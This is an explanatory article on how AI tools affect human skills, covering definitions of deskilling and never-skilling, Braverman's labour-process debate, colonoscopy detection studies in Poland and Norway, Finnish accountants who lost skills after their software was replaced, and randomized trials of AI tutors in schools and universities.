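# How AI Changes the Skills of Workers and Students

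## What deskilling means and how it differs from job loss

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had. Sociologists adopted the word in the 1970s to describe factory and office work. Doctors, teachers and economists now apply it to people who hand part of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), such as chatbots that draft text or programs that mark suspicious tissue on medical images. Deskilling differs from job loss because a person can keep the job, or pass the course, and still become less able to do the work alone. Using AI can also sometimes leave people able to do more on their own.

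Competence is the ability to do a kind of work to an accepted standard across the cases that come up. A competent translator, for example, can handle both a routine letter and an ambiguous clause in a contract. Competence consists of several skills, so a doctor could lose one and keep the others. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the medical literature by the skills that a British examination for trainee physicians covers, including physical examination, clinical judgement and talking with patients.

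Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while using an AI tool, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does that task, or a similar one, without it. For example, a student might solve 18 of 20 equations with a chatbot open and 11 the next day without it.

The terms for how AI can harm people's skills come mostly from medicine. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, as when a translator who once wrote fluent drafts spends three years correcting machine drafts and then struggles to write one from scratch. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it, as with a trainee who has only ever corrected machine drafts. Mis-skilling is learning wrong methods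 or judgments from the tool's errors, as when the trainee picks up a mistranslated legal term and keeps using it when working alone. The paper cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a chatbot's wrong answers about clinical cases. Missing an error is not the same as learning it, but mis-skilling would start that way.

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to do mental work, as when a translator asks an AI tool for a word instead of trying to recall it. It need not be harmful. Abdulnour and colleagues consider it useful for rote tasks because it frees attention for harder ones, but they worry about learners offloading clinical reasoning.

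One person can face several of these risks at once. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) argues that a doctor with long general experience may still be close to a beginner with an unfamiliar set of symptoms, and that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career. *AI as Teammate* (2026) rates deskilling the easiest of the risks to detect, because the person's results can be compared with their earlier ones, and in principle the easiest to repair, by bringing back the practice that the tool displaced. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results, so only a comparison with other trainees could reveal the gap. Natali and colleagues are less confident that deskilling is easy to detect, since it develops slowly and often affects rules of thumb and dealings with patients, which are hard to measure.

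### Deskilling of a person and deskilling of a job

*Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines deskilling first as a fall in the level of skill that a task requires, and then as the erosion of clinicians' own reasoning. Either can happen without the other. Satellite navigation immediately reduced the skill needed to drive a taxi, but drivers with thirty years' experience still knew every street. Pilots, however, can lose manual flying skills because autopilot does most of the flying, even though they still need those skills when it fails. *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (Belshaw, 2026) relates the pilots' situation to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work leaves people with the rare, hard cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them.

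The best-known account of how jobs lose skill is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). It builds much of its case on Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". As a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, Taylor concluded that his workers together knew ten times as much about the work as he did, and that this let them set their own pace. In 1880 he began metal-cutting experiments that lasted 26 years and included between 30,000 and 50,000 tests. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each step of a job. From then on, his machinists had to follow instructions based on the experiments instead of their own experience.

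Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's writings. Managers collect what the workers know and reduce it to rules. They move planning from the workshop to an office. Then they tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long it may take. Braverman called the second principle the separation of conception from execution and considered it the key to the whole system.

Employers split up skilled jobs partly for control and partly to lower labour costs. The cost argument goes back to Charles Babbage in 1832. Suppose a job takes eight hours, of which two need a craftsman at $40 an hour and six need only a labourer at $15. A craftsman who does all of it costs $320. An employer who splits the job pays $80 for the skilled part and $90 for the rest, $170 in all. Braverman expected managers to divide office work too, first separating mental work from manual work and then dividing the mental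 work by the same rule.

The book set off what sociologists call the labour-process debate. The main objection was that Braverman counted the skills that vanished and neglected the new ones that arose elsewhere, such as designing, programming and repairing the machine tools. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) criticized the thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, and most researchers who rated the skill content of occupations found a modest average rise. Braverman's account leaves some room for this, since moving the planning into an office creates new occupations there, but he held that the knowledge ends up with fewer people. An economy's average skill can rise while one trade loses most of its skill. The objection is therefore strong against the claim of a general decline, but much weaker against the claim that particular workers, such as machinists, were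 deskilled.

Natali and colleagues see Braverman's pattern in doctors who no longer make a diagnosis but approve or reject one proposed by an AI system. The parallel is loose, because a doctor may hand the work over willingly, with no manager planning it. For Belshaw, the important question in Braverman is who decides that a skill should go. On this view, giving up long division for a calculator does no harm if the person chose to do so and no longer gets any value from the skill.

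A job can be deskilled without disappearing. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied what happens to an occupation when automation removes some of its tasks. Where it removed the tasks that needed little expertise, wages rose and employment fell. Where it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose, because more people could now do the work. MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that their data cover more than 300 occupations between 1980 and 2018, and gives Thompson's example of taxi driving, where GPS lowered pay and brought in many more drivers.

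### Why employment figures miss a loss of skill

Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work. Suppose an insurer and a bank each employ ten analysts who average 70 out of 100 on a test of their work without AI, and both buy the same AI tool. The insurer keeps all ten, but two years later they average 60 on the same test, which is deskilling without displacement. The bank cuts its team to seven, and each of the seven still scores the same as before, so three people have lost their jobs but the remaining analysts have kept their skills.

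Employment statistics record how many people work, for how many hours and at what pay. They show a fall of 30 percent at the bank and no change at the insurer. The insurer's reports may not get worse either, and may even improve, because the analysts write them with the tool. The lost ten points would be noticed only if someone tested the analysts without the tool, or if the tool broke down.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, observes that the data AI companies collect from millions of conversations cover the tasks, the style of use and the output, but not whether users could later do the work alone.

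Average test scores can also mislead if the group changes. Suppose the team averaged 70 before the bank dismissed three analysts, who had averaged 56. The remaining seven average 76, so the team's average rises by six points although nobody learned anything. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same people over time.

Deskilling and job loss can reinforce each other. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers are vulnerable to this. Demand for their work has dropped most in coding, writing and image generation, and under short-term pressure to stay employable, they use AI to get by rather than to learn deeply, which leaves them with fewer skills to sell. The paper presents this as a risk, not a measured result. Job loss can also cut off training, since juniors who are not hired cannot learn on the job, and economists have begun to report declines in junior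 hiring at firms that adopt AI.

### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

A student who does well in practice with an AI tool has not necessarily learned much. Psychologists had reasons to separate performance from learning long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes that persist after a delay and carry over to new situations, and performance as what can be measured during practice or just after it. Several experiments in the review show how the two can move in opposite directions.

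When the British Postal Service wanted to know how to teach its staff to type the new postcodes, workers who practised for several hours a day reached any given speed in fewer days than those who spread the practice out, but the second group kept the skill better. In a mathematics experiment, students learned to find the volume of four kinds of solid. Those who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice, but those who practised the shapes in mixed order did better a week later.

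In a third experiment, children tossed beanbags at a target on the floor. Some practiced only from three feet, and others only from two and four feet. When everyone was tested from three feet, the children who had never practiced at that distance were more accurate.

The usual explanation is that the effort is part of how people learn. A student who meets problems in mixed order must work out each time which method applies, while one who has just solved three problems of the same kind can repeat the last method without thinking. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties. These difficulties don't feel helpful, and Bjork (1999) warned that learners can be fooled by their own performance during training.

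This worries people who study AI because a tool that supplies the method also removes the step of choosing it. The older experiments can't settle the matter, however, because they rearranged practice that learners still did themselves. An AI tool can do part of the practice for them, and it can also explain, correct and set harder problems. Not all difficulty is desirable, either. Fan describes a trial in which students who got only prompts to reflect on their work revised it less often than those who got direct advice.

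### How the standard experiment works

Most of the stronger evidence on AI and skill comes from one design, the randomized trial, and the basic version goes like this.

1. Researchers recruit a group of people, often students, and may test them first without AI.
2. Chance decides who gets the AI tool. Keen and reluctant people, strong and weak ones, then land in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so the researchers can put a later difference down to the tool.
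3. Both groups practise the same kind of task, one with the tool and one without. Scores at this stage show the AI group's assisted performance.
4. The researchers take the tool away.
5. Everyone sits the same test without AI, and the researchers compare the two groups' averages.

For Fan, the quantity that matters is ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ and K₁ are a person's unassisted ability before and after a period of using the tool. Fan separately defines Y as the output that the person and tool produce together during practice. A trial can find a large gain in Y while ΔK is zero or negative.

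Different studies use different tests, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. The size of an effect is then

effect = (average of the AI group − average of the other group) ÷ SD.

Suppose the AI group scores 85 in practice and the other group scores 65, but on the test without AI the AI group scores 56 and the other group 60. If the SD on the test is 16, the effect is (56 − 60) ÷ 16, or −0.25 SD. An average person in the AI group would then score higher than about 40 percent of the other group. A gain of 0.4 SD would move an average person from the 50th to about the 66th percentile. The insurer's ten-point fall would be half an SD if the SD on its test were 20, and two SDs if it were 5.

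In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, high school students learned French vocabulary either in a single 30-minute session or in ten minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same right after the last session, but seven days later the students who had spread out their study remembered more. If a trial of an AI tool tests people only on the day they practice, it could miss a later benefit or harm of this kind.

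Many trials randomly assign who gets an AI tool but let participants choose how to use it. Some ask for explanations and others for finished answers. If those who ask for explanations later score higher, the reason may be how they used the tool, or they may already have been more motivated. Fan found that none of the experiments under review had randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves.

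The design also suits beginners better than experienced workers. Most of these trials enroll at most a thousand students or novices, and many last only a few sessions, which is long enough to see whether someone learns a new skill. A skill built over ten years may take months of disuse to fade, and few employers would randomly deny some of their staff a useful tool for that long. To study experienced workers, researchers often have to compare the same people's unassisted results before and after the tool arrived, then rule out other changes that could explain a difference.

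## Whether experienced doctors and accountants lose skills they already have

Colonoscopy suits this before-and-after comparison unusually well because clinics already record how often their doctors find growths, and they can switch the AI tool on one day and off the next. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen, mostly while pulling the tube back out. Endoscopists mainly look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over years and that they can usually remove during the procedure. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026) estimate in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* that colonoscopies miss about 22 to 26 percent of adenomas.

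Computer-aided detection software analyses the live camera picture and highlights any patch that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. The doctor sees a box on the screen, sometimes with a sound, and decides whether the spot is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so it cannot detect a polyp behind a fold in the bowel if the doctor never looks there.

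Clinics judge endoscopists largely by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. An adenoma that the doctor misses stays in the bowel and may grow, and Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) note in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* that deaths from colorectal cancer are lower where the rate is higher. Most randomized trials have found that AI software raises the rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with the software and 36.7 percent without it.

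### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

Those trials measured how doctors perform with AI assistance. The best-known evidence on how they perform without it, after a period of using it, comes from four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the date of a patient's appointment determined whether the colonoscopy used AI, because the system automatically switched on for some days and off for others.

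*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in all. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

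Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After it arrived, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent) on days when they worked without it. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.6 to 10.5 points. That is a relative drop of about a fifth, roughly as large as the gain from the same device in a randomized trial. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

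Doctors did not appear to get worse at finding the most dangerous growths, though a study of this size could miss a decline. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per patient in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who work with an AI system come to rely on it and then become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they must decide without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise. The Polish team cite in support one experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when the software was running, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The eye-movement result is only indirect support, because it was recorded with the software on, while the fall in the Polish study occurred with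 it off.

It is also unclear whether this would be deskilling in the strict sense. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary drift cannot explain much of the fall, because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. But the same argument makes it hard to believe that a skill built over 27 years decayed in three months because of AI. Attention can slip that quickly, and a less attentive doctor may still have the skill.

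### Other explanations for the fall

The earlier procedures began in September and the later ones ended on 9 March, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the figures. The study includes no comparable centre that went without the software and no data from the previous winter. Its short window limits the effect of slow trends but not of seasonal changes.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting days with and without AI. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Doctors may also have worked faster, but the study had no data on how long each inspection took.

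The later patients were a little younger, with a median age of 59 against 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often. Budzyń and colleagues compared the two groups using an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding an adenoma in the later patients by the odds in the earlier ones. A ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio was 0.70 before adjusting for age and sex and 0.69 after, so the measured differences explain almost none of the fall. The adjustment could not account for everything, because the analysis sorted age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

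Zhou also objects that the paper leaves it unclear whether chance decided which of the later patients went without AI. If staff could book higher-risk patients on AI days, detection on the other days would look worse than it should. But this cannot fully explain the drop, because detection fell on the AI days too. Doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients on those days, or 25.3 percent, down from 28.4 percent in the autumn, when they worked without AI. The rate for all the later patients together was 24 percent, and moving patients between AI days and other days could not have lowered it.

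I think the 25.3 percent detection rate with the software is the most awkward number in the study, and it fits both accounts. Software that adds a fifth to detection should have raised the rate from 28.4 percent to about 34. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less watchful that the software could not make up the difference. Or perhaps the winter patients had fewer adenomas. If their unassisted rate was 21 percent, the software would have raised it to about 25.

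The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent and the rate for the fourteen men from 25.2 to 22.4, so the women account for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

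A commentary in the same journal, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers it an early signal that season, patient mix or time trends could still explain. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may be reallocating skill, watching each frame less closely and focusing on exposing more of the bowel lining and judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is off or wrong, for instance through regular practice without it. In a reply in the same issue, three members of the Polish team said their work generated a hypothesis but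 did not settle it.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

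The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The inexperienced doctors clearly found more while they had the software. Bernhofer and colleagues saw a larger gain at an Austrian hospital, where trainees using the software found adenomas in 42.9 percent of patients, compared with 21.5 percent for trainees in earlier years without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors had no detectable gain.

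The inexperienced group's detection rate was 36.3 percent after the software was removed, compared with 31.9 percent in the first phase. Most of that increase came from a change in how many colonoscopies each doctor did. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates, so the stronger doctors made up more of the final average. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03, practically no change. For the experienced doctors it was 0.93, which is also compatible with no change. Three of those six doctors had declined and three had improved.

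The trial found no lasting gain or loss, but it could have missed a modest one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. This interval overlaps with the Polish one, which runs from 0.53 to 0.89. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first. Doctors at that stage improve with practice, which could have hidden some harm from the software, and the trial had no comparison group of trainees who worked without it.

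The Norwegian outcome measure also differs from the Polish one. Doctors estimated the size of each polyp by eye, without needing a laboratory to confirm that it was an adenoma. Polyps under 5 millimetres did not count, yet the software helps most with these. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which the largest gain was in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors become less vigilant, they will probably miss the smallest growths first, and the Norwegian measure would not count those misses. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. Both results could therefore be right if doctors do lose skill, but mostly at finding small growths.

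Pedersen and colleagues prefer to explain the difference by timing. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any effect might therefore be temporary and fade once the software is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues summarize, does not fit this explanation well, because detection without the software held steady after a hospital adopted it. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could have masked a decline.

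The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied less on the software. They had to turn it on themselves, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some had little enthusiasm for it. If the software never changed how they searched, removing it would not affect their performance. To settle the question, Budzyń and colleagues want randomized crossover trials, in which chance decides the order in which doctors work with and without AI.

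### Accountants who lost their software

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that in a survey of US health-care workers published in June 2026, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Such worries don't show whether clinicians are losing skills, and workers can lose skills without worrying. A group of Finnish accountants had "no worries whatsoever", in the words of one of them, during the years when they forgot part of their job.

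The accountants' software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense. It managed fixed assets, the machinery, cars and buildings that a company owns for years and writes down in value as they age. In Finland, a company may write down the same asset at different speeds in its accounts and its tax return. If a machine loses €10,000 of value a year in the accounts and €25,000 in the tax return, somebody has to record the €15,000 difference every year. Otherwise the figures stop matching, and after several years it becomes hard to trace where the mismatch began. The accountants only had to enter an asset's price and the method for writing it down, and the software did the rest and filled in the tax form.

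*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the firm used the software for more than a decade. A fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), dates its arrival to 2008, seven years before managers replaced it in 2015 to simplify the firm's systems. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

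In many cases, the accountants no longer knew how to calculate and report the write-downs. Some did not know that the yearly difference had to be recorded at all, because the old software had always done it in the background. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports. When the head of the unit asked one accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

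The loss had stayed hidden because the software worked so well. The tax office rarely had questions, and when it did, the software had already drafted an answer, which one accountant copied and pasted. The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom read the explanations. One colleague attended outside training and was supposed to pass on rule changes; the firm encouraged the others to attend but never required it or tested them. That colleague left soon after the switch. The accountants could not tell managers which features the new system needed because they did not know everything the old one had done.

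Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used interviews with 16 people to build a model of how workers lose skills. Handing a tedious task to software makes the work easier, so people rely on the software more. Because nothing goes wrong, they stop following what it does, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. Their skill fades, so the task becomes harder to do alone and they need the software more. The firm goes through a similar loop, in which its results improve, so managers see no reason to spend money on keeping skills up.

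The evidence on the accountants also has gaps. Nobody tested them before or after the switch, so the evidence that they lost skills comes from their recollections and the errors that followed. Only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems, and one of them had never done the work by hand, so hers is a case of never-skilling rather than skill loss. Some of the errors may also reflect poor planning, as managers had not understood how much the old software did. Still, the errors reached clients and the tax agency, and experienced staff could not fix them without help, which a lapse of attention would not easily explain. The accountants had also handed over far more of their work than the endoscopists, who still steer the camera and search the bowel themselves in every procedure.

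The accountants recovered at least part of their skills. They worked out the old software's methods from its spreadsheets and stored client records, read the tax rules, solved sample cases together and wrote manuals. The firm also sent them on courses, which were now compulsory. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving, though Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not show that everyone returned to their earlier level. This fits the view in *AI as Teammate* that renewed practice can repair deskilling, but the recovery was slow, and one manager remembered the period as excruciating. He saw some good in the "return to the roots" but thought profits in outsourced accounting were too thin to keep doing this work by hand.

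## AI tutors in school and university courses

Unlike the endoscopists and accountants, who knew their work before software took over part of it, students are still learning theirs. Their main risk is therefore never-skilling, which researchers can test for with randomized trials.

### A chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in Turkey

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the results describe AI well behind what pupils use now.

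The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, each reviewing a topic their teacher had already covered. In the first part, they solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. In the second, they took an exam alone, without notes, book or AI. Each class was randomly assigned to practise without AI, with GPT Base or with GPT Tutor. GPT Base behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem on request. GPT Tutor was the same model with longer instructions, developed with teachers' input. According to Tech & Learning, a magazine for educators, it was instructed to help pupils find the answer without giving it away.

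During practice, the GPT Base classes scored 48 percent higher than the classes without AI, and the GPT Tutor classes scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base classes scored 17 percent lower than the classes that had practiced without AI, while the GPT Tutor classes did no better or worse. These percentages are relative, so if the classes without AI had averaged 60 on the exam, the GPT Base classes would have averaged about 50.

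Bastani and colleagues found that pupils using GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it, while those using GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. A pupil can copy a full solution without deciding which method fits the problem. GPT Tutor withheld the solution, so pupils had to keep working to finish.

That seems to have prevented the harm. Pupils with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but their exam scores showed no detectable gain over those of pupils without AI. In Fan's terms, Y was very large, but ΔK was no larger than without AI. The trial also can't fully separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' input, which may have made GPT Tutor's explanations more accurate.

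Pupils misjudged how both tools affected their learning. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes surveys in which GPT Base users did not think the chatbot had made them learn less, and GPT Tutor users wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Bjork warned of this misjudgment, and it means a school can't find out whether a tutor works by asking the pupils.

The exam came right after practice, so the trial measured what pupils could do soon after losing the AI. Some of the 17 percent gap may reflect how suddenly they lost it, since people in some laboratory experiments give up sooner once an AI tool is gone. A test weeks later might have shown a smaller or larger gap.

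### Three trials from 2026

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google ran in Sierra Leone with Fab AI and the country's education ministry. It involved 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 classes. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads a learner through a problem step by step. Google asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, 12 hours in all, in place of some ordinary teaching. Teachers decided when pupils used it, and about 69 percent of pupils did.

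The Gemini classes finished 0.26 SD ahead in mathematics. If the tool made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 3 of 100 such trials. The result is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.49 SD based on a rough calculation from the published figures. Google presents the gain as learning, which assumes that pupils took the final test without Gemini. The company was testing its own product, although it registered its plan in advance.

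The Tennessee trial lasted much longer but showed much less. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils who were weak in mathematics at 18 middle schools for two years. The pupils used Khan Academy, a website with mathematics lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which the schools had set to coach rather than give answers. The site filled the pupils' existing daily remedial sessions, so it replaced other remedial work and the school fixed the time. But pupils had to choose to open Khanmigo, as the education news site Chalkbeat points out.

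Over a school year, the programme raised mathematics scores by roughly 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, a gain of 1.3 national percentile ranks each term. These ranks come from standardized tests, which pupils normally take without a tutor. Pupils using Khan Academy without AI make similar gains, so Khanmigo may have added nothing. Pupils seldom used it, and when they did, they rarely discussed the mathematics with it. They largely stopped using it when it withheld answers, according to a summary on EdWorkingPapers, the site that hosts the paper.

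Oreopoulos and Low also estimate that a pupil who took an active part for a full year would gain 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, calls this the number to anchor on. But the estimate covers the whole programme, including the ordinary exercises, so it is poor evidence of the AI tutor's effect. Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the technology is ready for a keen student but that "most students don't use it that way."

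*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. Half the instructors were randomly assigned to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew its answers from course materials that the instructor selected. Students decided whether and when to use it.

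Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with access to the assistant. Across all the courses, the gap was 0.29 SD and less certain. Homework scores were unchanged or lower, depending on the estimate. Students with access also participated less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, by 0.90 SD. Students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to report asking the instructor fewer questions. The assistant may therefore have replaced some of the contact and coursework through which students learn.

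These grades are an imperfect measure of unassisted performance. A course grade usually combines exams with work done at home, where any student can use a chatbot. This is one reason universities are changing their exams. Students who hand in fewer assignments can also lose marks even if they know no less.

The biggest problem is that few students used the assistant. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) notes that only about 15 percent of students with access opened it, and about 40 percent of those used it only once. If the whole effect came through these users, each one's score would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to drop an average student almost to the bottom of the class. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason alone.

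The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. Perhaps an official AI tool made them feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework, and Liu and colleagues say that the wider AI environment matters for the results. The result could also be due to chance, because random assignment balances thirty instructors much less reliably than thousands of students, and a few strict graders in one group could move the average. Jennifer King Rice, Maryland's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had produced no clear findings. The university is holding off on a wider release. The trial is weak evidence that an AI tutor harms learning, but better evidence that adding one to a course website does not get students to study with it.

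### Does the design of the tool explain the results?

The Turkish trial provides the strongest evidence that a tutor's design matters, because it assigned versions to pupils at random and the harm appeared only with the version that gave answers. The Maryland assistant also gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues classified the students' requests and found that about 74 percent were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work.

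But Khanmigo also withheld answers, and its pupils lost interest. In Turkey, pupils had the tutor during a session set aside for practice problems, so they had a reason to keep using it, while pupils in Tennessee could ignore it and continue with the exercises. Withholding answers prevents copying, but pupils can still avoid the effort by not opening the tutor.

Some newer designs change the choice of problems as well as the hints. In a later trial, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung gave every student the same AI tutor, but for half of them software also chose the next problem, based on a running estimate of what the student knew. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, an interview from the Wharton School, Bastani reports that this group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. AEI, an American think tank, reports that students wrote the exam by hand without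 devices. The higher-scoring group had not completed more problems or harder ones, but had spent longer on the work and made more attempts. Because both groups had the tutor, the trial tested the effect of choosing problems this way, not the effect of the tutor.

Another experiment, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), changed what happens after a mistake. Pupils practised until they got three answers in a row right. That rule alone did not improve results on a delayed test. Adding an AI tutor that took pupils through each error step by step brought some gains, mostly on the kind of problem they had practised, but the gains were only marginally significant. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, pupils without the tutor saw a worked solution, which they could skim before moving on.

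The design of AI tutors therefore matters a good deal. The gains so far are modest, and they come from tools that both withhold answers and select what the student does next.

### Does supervision by a teacher explain them?

Teachers affect how much pupils use a tool. About 69 percent of pupils used Gemini when their teachers led the lessons, compared with 15 percent at Maryland, where use was optional. Usage in an Arizona school district fell between the two. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that teachers there assigned problems to 6,000 middle schoolers on a site with an AI tutor, and half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week. As a rule of thumb, only about 5 percent of pupils use educational software as directed.

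Arizona pupils who reached two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who did less. Pupils were not randomly assigned to practise, so those who did more may have been more motivated. The organisation that commissioned the study equated the difference to three extra months of learning. Google equates its 0.26 SD gain in Sierra Leone to 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning, and at that rate the Arizona difference would be worth six to nine months. These conversions depend on how much pupils in a given place normally learn in a year, so SDs are the safer way to compare studies.

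Better evidence for supervision comes from studies of smartphones, which can't do the work for the pupil. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes two large randomized trials in Chinese classrooms, where smartphone use lowered performance when it was unstructured and raised it when teachers guided it.

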